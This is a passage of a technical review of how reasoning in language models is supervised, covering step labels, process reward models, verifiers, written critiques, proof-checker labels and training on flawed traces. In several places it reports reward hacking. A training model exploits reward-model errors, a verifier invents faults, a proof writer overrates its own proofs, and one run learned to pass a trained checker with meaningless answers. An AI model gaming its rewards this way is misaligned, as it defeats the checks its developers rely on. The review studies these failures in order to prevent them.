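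Selecting thoughts by how well they predict a text therefore favours whatever reasoning leads to that text. This will usually be careful reasoning if the article is careful, but a careless article's fallacies will be written out in full. A builder could reduce the harm by removing or tagging unsound documents before adding thoughts. For documents that stay in, Wang and colleagues' format lets the imagined expert object, because the thoughts come after the document and don't have to predict it. They did not test this advantage.

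## Labelling steps and training models to check them

Missing reasoning that is added to a text can still be unsound, and long arguments go wrong easily. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being sound and mistakes are independent, a 50-step argument has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of being sound throughout. Step labels show which of the 50 steps was at fault, which an outcome label doesn't. Researchers have mostly used step labels to train verifiers, which then pick the best of several answers or reward a model that is learning to reason.

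### Two ways to label a step

People can read each step and mark it right or wrong. This is slow, so many builders use a model to estimate the labels instead. The model continues the solution several times from a given step, and that step's label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If three of eight do, the label is 0.375.

This score measures the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step is sound. Suppose a solution to the train problem begins, "95 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes." The step is wrong, but if the model corrects the error and gets the right answer in three of its eight continuations, the step gets 0.375. A sound first step in a very hard problem may get 0 because the model can't finish the problem.

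Turning the score into a yes-or-no label doesn't help much, because a sound step and an unsound one can be equally likely to be marked wrong. Suppose a step is marked wrong only if all eight continuations fail. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of finishing a hard problem from a sound step, all eight will fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. The probability is the same for an unsound step from which the model has a 10 per cent chance of recovering.

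The results also depend on which model writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that when the model corrects itself, faulty steps look better than they are. If each continuation had a 50 per cent chance of recovering, a faulty step would pass the eight-continuation test more than 99 per cent of the time. The method also needs a known final answer to compare with, which most proofs don't have. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that Math-Shepherd, a well-known dataset of this kind, is still tied to the final answer.

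### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Annotators saw a model's solution beside a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

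The researchers used the labels to train a reward model, which chose among 96 solutions to each test problem. They also trained reward models on outcome labels alone. Error rates in per cent:

| How the model learned to solve problems | How it chose among its solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
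| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Supervising the steps hardly changed how often the final answer was right, but it greatly reduced bad reasoning behind right answers. Most of that reduction came from imitating people's written solutions. The difference between 4.4 and 3.5 in the last two rows is too small to mean much, because the annotators checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed.

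Surprisingly, the reward model trained on outcome labels made predictions that matched the step labels better than the outcome labels. In school word problems, a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, so judging the steps may be the easiest way to predict the outcome. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not hold for other kinds of problems.

OpenAI repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used the harder contest problems of MATH and collected about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions. They published the labels as PRM800K, named after "process reward model", the usual term for a reward model that scores steps.

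Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. They stopped at the first negative step. Before starting, each annotator had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of 30 test questions, and the researchers hid more test questions among the later work.

To avoid paying people to mark obvious mistakes, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, which must have misjudged at least one step in each. As a result, only 14 per cent of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, though 73 per cent of the labelled steps were correct. In a smaller trial, each label on solutions chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

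The reward model estimates the probability p_i that each step is correct, and scores a solution of n steps by multiplying them:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18, even though the other nine are still at 0.99.

When choosing among many solutions from a fixed model, the step-trained reward model got 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out MATH problems right. On 234 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and contest mathematics, it got 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3 for a majority vote. PRM800K contains no physics or chemistry, so this is some evidence of transfer, although exam questions in those subjects involve plenty of calculation.

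The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a fairer test with smaller models. They used their large reward model in place of the annotators to label the same solutions both by step and by outcome. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the DeepMind result to scale. With few step labels and many outcome labels, the two methods perform about equally well, and step labels give better results as their number grows.

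They also suggest that this is because nearly every solution to a hard problem contains a mistake somewhere, so labelling another solution "wrong" adds little information. It is still informative to label, for example, the first six steps correct and the seventh wrong.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions. Using one to train the model that writes them turned out to be harder. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this while developing its R1 reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three reasons for dropping it:

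- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough.
- A model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Retraining the reward model to fix them takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek used outcome rewards instead. Its report adds that step-level reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and that DeepSeek's failure with them doesn't prove they can't work in training. *VeriGate* (2026) still describes them as risky when they supply the main reward, for much the same reason as the third one DeepSeek gave.

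The second reason got support the same month from Alibaba's Qwen team. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources. They then tested how well it could choose the best of eight solutions, and how well it could find the first wrong step in ProcessBench, the collection that Zheng and colleagues had experts mark:

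| Source of the labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers when choosing from eight (%) | Score for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations per step | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by a larger Qwen model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human labels were the best for finding errors, even though they covered less than a third as many solutions. The order is reversed for choosing answers, so a builder who looked only at those scores would have picked the labels that were worst for finding errors. All three also did slightly worse at choosing answers than a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2. A test that counts only final answers can reward a model for guessing the outcome, which is what continuation labels teach.

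The difference was greatest for solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels caught an average of 4 per cent of these, compared with 38 per cent for the one trained on PRM800K.

Zhang and colleagues improved the continuation-based labels by keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judging model agreed on where it first went wrong. This kept about 40 per cent of the data, and training on it worked about as well as training on all the judging model's labels. With a larger collection filtered the same way, their final 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 at finding errors and caught 54 per cent of the solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. The filter works because the two sources tend to make different mistakes, so it would miss a fallacy that both overlooked.

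### DeepSeekMath-V2: a corpus of scored proofs

In November 2025 DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning, this time in whole proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built what is probably the closest working example of a corpus of labelled good and bad reasoning. They had noticed that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and approved other invalid ones.

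They began with 17,503 contest problems that call for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with small errors or gaps
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious omission

These labels apply to the whole proof. The detail about individual steps comes from the verifier, which has to write a review of the proof's problems and then give a score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward in reinforcement learning is

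$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that the review follows the required format. Giving 0.5 to a proof that an expert scored 0 earns half the reward.

This reward has a loophole. The verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0 while complaining about faults that don't exist, and still get full marks. So the mathematicians also scored a set of reviews, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. It checks whether the faults in a review are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

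$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

so an invented fault now costs it the reward even when the score is right. The average quality of its reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both those quality figures and the reward, so the real improvement may be smaller.

Next, the researchers trained a proof writer against the verifier. At first, when they asked it to write a proof and review it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found mistakes. They therefore rewarded the self-review too:

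$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{review}}$$

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_review is high if the writer gives its own proof the same score as the verifier does and the meta-verifier accepts its reasons. The possible rewards show what this encourages:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Reward if the self-review is accurate | Reward if the self-review claims a perfect proof |
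|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, and fixing the fault before handing in the proof pays best.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for both the verifier and the experts to spot. The researchers then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier reviews each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every review that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
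3. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
4. If no review finds a real problem, the proof gets 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

Repeated reviews make this possible. If a single review has a 10 per cent chance of catching a subtle mistake, eight reviews will catch it 57 per cent of the time and 64 reviews will almost always catch it. But repeated reviews also produce false alarms. If each review has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a good proof, only about 4 per cent of good proofs would pass 64 reviews without an objection. The meta-verifier is meant to reject these false alarms, and checking a stated objection is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement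 in spot checks, but don't say how often the two differed.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, not the verifier, graded these proofs. The model needed a lot of computing to get these results. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reviews of each, which is 4,096 reviews before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

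This answers part of DeepSeek's earlier case against step rewards. Nobody had to define a step, because the verifier could point to a problem anywhere in the proof. Experts had to label only the early proofs. The researchers kept retraining the verifier on proofs it found difficult, which should make it harder to exploit, though retraining also complicates the process, which was one of *DeepSeek-R1*'s objections. But Shao and colleagues tested the model only on mathematics. They also didn't compare it with a model trained with the same computing power but without the scored proofs, so we can't say how much of its performance came from the labels.

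### Training on written critiques

The reviews in DeepSeekMath-V2 are critiques, which explain what is wrong as well as marking it. Take this short proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three neighbouring numbers.
2. At least one of them is even, and one is divisible by 3.
3. The product is therefore divisible by 2 and by 3.
4. Any number divisible by both a and b is divisible by ab, so the product is divisible by 6.

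The general claim in step 4 is false, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The conclusion is still correct, because 2 and 3 have no common factor. If step 4 were only labelled "wrong", a model would have to guess whether the error is in the conclusion, the rule or the arithmetic. A critique that gives the counterexample and the missing condition could teach the model something it can use in other proofs.

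A labelling scheme that stops at the first error would also treat this slip as if it were fatal. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end, separate fatal errors from recoverable ones such as this, and write an analysis with suggested corrections. Long proofs written by models often contain a small slip early and a serious mistake later, and a first-error label would record only the slip.

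Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on about 2,000 of these annotations. Another model compared each critique with the expert's and rewarded the verifier for finding the same errors for the same reasons. They had chosen difficult proofs, most of which were flawed, and a verifier trained on those alone could have learned to reject nearly everything. So they used the experts' corrections to repair flawed proofs and added about 1,200 repaired ones as good examples. Each repair produces a pair of proofs, one bad and one good, much like a generated argument and its invalid twin, but with mistakes that a model really made.

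The resulting system judged held-out proofs better than GPT-5.5 did, but it had the advantage of checking each proof eight times and accepting only those that passed every check.

Critiques may also be useful earlier in training. Before training their large models on PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues trained them on a mathematical corpus of about 1.5 billion tokens, roughly a third of which was data on grading critiques. They don't report what that third contributed.

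None of this shows that learning to criticise arguments makes a model better at producing them. The proof writer in DeepSeekMath-V2 started from the trained verifier, so it had practised both, but Shao and colleagues didn't train a writer that hadn't practised criticism.

### Step labels from a proof checker

Expert annotation remains the bottleneck for critiques and step labels. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, got step labels for ordinary written proofs from Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Their method has four stages:

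1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, tries to prove a theorem. It writes each step twice, once in English and once in Lean.
2. Lean checks the formal steps in order. The model never sees the results, so it can't quietly repair its mistakes.
3. A second model reads the first error message. It decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the Lean code, and gets one chance to fix the code.
4. English steps before the first mathematical error get the label "correct", and that step and all later ones get "incorrect".

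This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotation. The verifier learns only from the English text and is never given the Lean code.

To compare these labels with PRM800K, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each for the same number of updates. The five tests use different measures, all out of 100:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean's labels |
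|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out proofs from the same collection | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify (recent contest problems) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench (finding the first error) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench (mostly short solutions) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

PRM800K kept its lead only on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. Lean's labels may not be the reason the new collection led elsewhere, because it also contains proofs rather than solutions with a final answer, and the researchers didn't try having a model label the same proofs.

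The gain was small in practical use. Given 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the new verifier chose a correct proof 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.2 per cent for the verifier trained on PRM800K and 32.4 per cent for a random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79 per cent of all the proofs, although only 30 per cent were correct.

Lean never accepts an invalid formal proof, but many of the "incorrect" labels on English steps seem to be wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read some of the steps that the pipeline had rejected. It judged most of the steps sound when the cause was a technical problem with the Lean code, so the researchers removed those proofs. It also judged 26 of 60 rejected steps sound in the two most common remaining categories. If that judgement is right, more than two in five of the rejections in this sample were mistaken. Training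 on the labels helped anyway, which suggests that a verifier can learn from quite noisy labels, as long as sound steps are labelled "correct" more often than faulty ones are.

The researchers also found that reinforcement learning on final answers raised a model's share of right answers from 30.0 to 47.5 per cent but did not improve its checking of proofs. Practice at judging solutions may matter more than step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained to judge whole solutions, using only outcome labels, can also learn to find wrong steps. This extends what Uesato and colleagues noticed four years earlier.

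### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier can accept a bad argument or reject a good one, and a single accuracy figure hides which it does more often. Kong and colleagues tested leading models in July 2026 on 888 proofs that experts had marked. In the last column, the model also had to find the right faults. Figures in per cent:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
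|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

The models differed mostly in how often they accepted invalid proofs. The test leaves out proofs that are easy to judge, so the models would do better on a random sample. The last column matters most for training on a model's critiques, since even the best two models gave a sound explanation for only a little over half of the invalid proofs.

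One remedy is to reject a proof if any check finds an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that a majority vote among several checks hardly helps, because most checks miss a subtle error and outvote the one that catches it. Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof at the first error. On 1,000 olympiad solutions, GPT-5-mini caught about 82 per cent of the flawed proofs with this method, compared with about 66 per cent with a single check. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92 to 85 per cent.

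The researchers read 20 proofs that experts had labelled correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected. In ten of them, GPT-5-mini had found a serious error that the experts had missed, and its objection was nonsense in only four. For a much weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. A builder with a strong verifier could therefore use its objections to recheck the human labels.

Even the simplest verifier, a program that compares a final answer with the known one, makes mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs on answers to mathematics problems. More than 99 per cent of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86 per cent of the right answers on average, and 78 per cent on the hardest dataset. They can reject a right answer written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

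Each time the program rejects a right answer, training pushes the model away from that answer. Suppose four of 16 attempts at the train problem are right, but the program rejects one of the four because it gives the answer as "quarter past four". The average reward falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. Under GRPO, before rescaling, the rejected attempt scores about −0.19, the same as the wrong attempts, instead of 0.75.

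A language model can recheck rejected answers. In these experiments, adding a small one to do this raised the trained model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. The researchers then trained the small model to check answers, which made it more accurate on their fixed test set but worse when used in reinforcement learning. After about 450 rounds, the model being trained had learned to pass the check with meaningless answers. Its rewards rose sharply, while its answers got worse according to GPT-4o, which served as an independent judge.

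A different verifier, trained to output only a verdict, didn't have this problem in the same kind of run. This is a concern for critique training, because a written critique gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier guards against bad critiques, but it is also a trained model that writes out its analysis. Accuracy on a fixed set of arguments is therefore not enough to show that a verifier is suitable for providing rewards. A builder should also test it in a long training run and have an independent judge regularly grade a sample of the arguments it accepts.

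## What flawed reasoning teaches a model

Most builders throw away traces that a verifier rejects, but several studies since 2025 suggest that this wastes useful data. In these studies, models trained only on traces with wrong answers performed nearly as well as models trained only on traces with right answers, and sometimes better. These results are weak evidence that sound reasoning hardly matters in training data, because a wrong answer can come from mostly good reasoning, and in one of the studies most of the traces marked wrong may have been right.

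### Three uses for a bad example

A flawed solution to the train problem might read, "95 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes, an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 25 minutes later it is 16:05." The first clause is false, but the rest follows from it.

A builder can have the model imitate this trace as if it were a good one. If x is the question and y the flawed trace, the loss is the usual one for fine-tuning:

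$$L_{\text{imitate}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This pushes the model towards the false conversion, but also towards the good habits of splitting off a whole hour and adding the time in two stages.

A builder can also warn the model. A mark such as "flawed" can go before the trace, like the tags on web pages, so that the model predicts y given the mark. Or a correction z can follow the mistake:

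$$L_{\text{correct}} = -m\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x, y, z_{<t})$$

With m = 0, the model has the mistake in its context but is not trained to write it, while with m = 1 it learns to write both the mistake and the correction.

The remaining option is to make the flawed trace less likely. The simplest loss is the total probability that the model gives to wrong attempts:

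$$L_{\text{penalise}} = \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead compares a flawed trace y⁻ with a good trace y⁺ for the same question:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here p_ref is the model before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from p_ref. The loss falls when the good trace gains probability relative to the flawed one.

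### Training on 25,778 wrong answers

The largest direct comparison of right and wrong traces dates from October 2026. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. A program that checks final answers accepted 22,222 of the traces and rejected 25,778. The researchers then trained one copy of each student on the accepted traces and another on the rejected ones, with no marks or corrections. Average scores in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks and on three in science, general knowledge and programming:

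| Student | Maths: before | Right answers | Wrong answers | Other: before | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

When a second set of runs with a different loss is included, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7 per cent of the other students' accuracy in mathematics. That accuracy includes what the students could already do before training. Their improvement from training was 94.7 per cent of the other students' improvement.

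The students even got better at the problems whose wrong answers they had studied. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved 13.1 per cent of the training problems before training, 34.6 per cent after training on wrong answers to them, and 36.4 per cent after training on right ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to work through a problem in steps, using knowledge it already has. In support, they found that a larger model improved about as much from training on 444 problems it could already solve at least seven times in eight as from training on 3,000 random problems.

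One of their examples shows why a model can learn this from a wrong trace. The problem is to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 2008/4, or 502. The wrong trace rewrites the fractions correctly and sees that they cancel, but starts counting from 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2. A student model that imitates this trace learns a useful method along with one mistake.

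Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct in this way, so the result mostly concerns small, local mistakes. The wrong-answer set also has a larger share of hard problems, because a problem that Qwen3-4B solves 15 times in 16 adds 15 traces to the right-answer set and only one to the wrong-answer set. The harder problems may make up for some of the bad steps.

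The benefit of adding wrong traces shrank as the number of right traces grew. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 512 right traces averaged 20.4 per cent in mathematics. Adding five wrong traces for each right one raised this to 26.4 per cent, almost the same as training on all 22,222 right traces for fewer passes. But the mixed set was six times as large as the set of 512, and the student went through each 15 times, so it also got six times as much training.

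A loss that gives less weight to surprising tokens might keep a model from learning the slips, but it would also give less weight to surprising tokens that are useful. Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss, −log p, with −p. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 gets a push 100 times weaker under −p. The −p loss worked well on short traces, but on traces averaging 9,000 tokens it cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 46.4 to 17.0 per cent. The researchers think this happened because long reasoning depends on unlikely tokens, such as those that begin a change of direction.

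### What "wrong" meant in "Learning from Mistakes"

An earlier study found something more striking than a tie. In January 2026, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, reported that wrong-answer traces in mathematics did far more than right-answer ones for a student's performance outside mathematics. They used about 3,600 traces of each kind, written by Qwen3-8B. Average scores for one student, Qwen2.5-7B:

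| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Right answers | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Wrong answers | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |

Averaged over five student models, training on wrong-answer traces gave scores 12.0 points higher in general reasoning and 4.1 points higher in planning and medicine. Tian and colleagues argue that mistakes are more varied than successes, so a student fits them more slowly and is less likely to settle on shortcuts that work only in mathematics. Consistent with this explanation, the loss fell more gradually on wrong-answer traces.

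To show how varied the mistakes were, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each wrong-answer trace to a category. They did the same for a second experiment, in which the traces answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects:

| Category | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation System | 2,599 (71%) | 2,024 (23%) |
| Understanding | 435 (12%) | 1,056 (12%) |
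| Special Cases, such as hallucination | 301 (8%) | 1,137 (13%) |
| Logical | 195 (5%) | 4,116 (47%) |
| All others | 130 (4%) | 364 (4%) |
| Total | 3,660 | 8,697 |

According to the prompt in the paper's appendix, the "Evaluation System" category covers traces where the reference answer is incorrect or the checking program failed to read a correct answer. The fault in these cases lies in the scoring rather than the reasoning. If Gemini was right, about seven in ten of the "negative" mathematics traces contained no mistake that explains the label.

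Gemini may have judged too many traces correct, since it had to choose a single category for each one and could have accepted a well-written wrong solution over a correct reference answer. But even if half of the 2,599 traces it judged correct were wrong, more than a third of the wrong-answer set would still be correct. The category counts are therefore weak evidence that the students learned from varied failures of reasoning.

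Something else must explain at least part of the 12-point lead. Checking programs often misjudge answers in an unusual form, and reference answers are probably wrong more often for hard problems. The rejected traces may therefore cover a wider range of questions and answers than the accepted ones. That could help a student model on multiple-choice tests, regardless of how good the reasoning is. Tian and colleagues balanced the number of traces but don't report matching the problems.

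The MMLU experiment is a better test of real mistakes, since about three-quarters of its wrong traces fell into other categories. The advantage outside the training field was much smaller in this experiment, averaging 2.0 points in mathematics and 1.4 in planning and medicine. Two of the five students did slightly better at mathematics after training on right answers. Yu and colleagues' students also showed no large advantage outside mathematics.

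Tian and colleagues go on to propose training on everything and weighting each trace by how slowly the student is learning it. If a trace's loss fell by Δ since the last pass, its weight is

$$w = \alpha\,(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta))$$

With β = 12, a trace whose loss has not changed gets a weight of 0.5α, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23α. This weighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 52.7 to 55.2 in mathematics and from 65.6 to 67.3 in general reasoning. The rule risks giving a high weight to traces that make no sense, since these can be slow to learn, just like traces that use an unfamiliar method.

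### Why outcome labels can't settle the question

*Shape of Thought* (December 2025) includes a pair of traces in which the one with the wrong answer has the better argument. The task is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if the four must include English and at least one mathematics course. Three choices include both mathematics courses, three include only algebra and three include only geometry, so the correct answer is nine.

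One trace divides the problem into these cases but miscounts the ways to choose two of the three remaining courses, getting six instead of three. Its total is therefore 15, and a checker rejects it. The other trace counts "algebra and another mathematics course" and "geometry and another mathematics course" as new cases, although they repeat the case with both courses. It finds three ways for each and gets nine by luck, so an outcome label marks it as right.

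Such cases may be common. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from each of two models. Four of the right-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B had bad reasoning, and six of its wrong-answer traces had only minor problems. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the numbers were two and seven. Forty traces are too few to estimate precise rates, but both kinds of mismatch clearly occurred in both models.

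Comparing models trained on right-answer traces with models trained on wrong-answer traces can obscure the effect of sound reasoning, because both sets mix sound and unsound steps. Suppose that 80 per cent of the steps in the right-answer traces are sound, compared with 70 per cent in the wrong-answer traces, and that a student model's score rises in proportion to the share of sound steps, gaining 20 points between none and all. Training on the two sets would then produce a difference of only 2 points. A researcher might conclude that soundness hardly matters, when the difference is small because the two sets are similar in soundness.

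Model-written traces also differ from human ones in style, which accounts for some of their advantage as training data. Chandra and colleagues found that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 17 per cent on MATH after training on correct human solutions, 19 per cent after training on wrong-answer traces from a larger Gemma model, and 23 per cent after training on that model's right-answer traces. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add nothing, the student's score rose from 17 to 20 per cent. Paraphrasing raised a 9-billion-parameter student's score from 30 to 37 per cent.

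Training on wrong-answer traces worked much less well than training on right-answer traces in Countdown, a game where the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target (for example, 86 − 50 + 63 − 42 = 57). The three student models scored between 16 and 21 per cent after training on wrong-answer traces and between 34 and 38 per cent after training on right-answer ones. A failed Countdown trace may contain correct sums, but it doesn't find a combination that reaches the target, so it can't show a good method with a slip at the end.

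### Adding nonsense on purpose

A more direct test is to vary the reasoning and keep the style the same. Chandra and colleagues asked the larger Gemma model for completely flawed solutions. One of its problems states that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many lemons 4 gallons would need. The answer is 3. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26. The researchers mixed traces like this with right-answer ones and trained the small Gemma student on each mixture:

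| Training traces | Best score on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 23 |
| Ordinary wrong answers only | 19 |
| 25% nonsense, 75% right answers | 18 |
| 50% nonsense | 14 |
| 75% nonsense | 12 |
| 100% nonsense | 8 |

The student scored 12 per cent before any fine-tuning, so training on pure nonsense made it worse. Style can't explain the decline. The student's initial loss was 0.55 to 0.59 on every model-written set and 0.86 on the human solutions, which suggests that the nonsense was about as familiar to it as the good traces.

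This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a student learns from the soundness of the steps. It also helps gauge the earlier results, since training on ordinary wrong-answer traces worked about as well as training on a set that was one-quarter nonsense. But the experiment used one small student, and with 500 test questions, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. Because the mistakes were absurd, the experiment also doesn't show how much harm comes from believable fallacies, the kind a collection of everyday arguments would mostly contain.

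### Mistakes followed by corrections

Flawed steps can be more useful if the training text then corrects them. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues pretrained small models on computer-generated school mathematics problems. Before some steps they inserted a false start, such as trying to work out a quantity before the necessary numbers were known, followed by a marker to show it was retracted. Models trained on this text solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of flawless text.

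The researchers did not need to exclude the false starts from the loss, so m = 1 worked, and the models seldom made such errors on new problems. But a model first trained only on flawless solutions did not get the same benefit from light fine-tuning on corrected mistakes later.

A flawless solution can't show a model how to recover from a mistake, because it contains none. Recovery matters a lot in long arguments. If a model gets 1 per cent of its steps wrong, a 50-step argument has about a 60 per cent chance of being free of mistakes. If the model corrects half of its mistakes, the chance that none remains rises to about 78 per cent.

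The correction has to be real, though. Tian and colleagues print a trace about a driver's average speed in which the model reads each square on a graph as 40 miles instead of 20. It gets 64 miles an hour, twice the right answer. It checks its work several times, but repeats the misreading each time and accepts the answer. A student model that imitates this trace will learn to write "let me check" without learning how to check its work.

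*ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a student model to repair failed reasoning. During reinforcement learning, prompts included a strong model's failed attempts at hard problems. The student had to find the errors and write a new solution, and the reward depended only on that solution's answer. Many prompts included a failed attempt early in training, but none did by the end, because the student won't be given one when it is in use.

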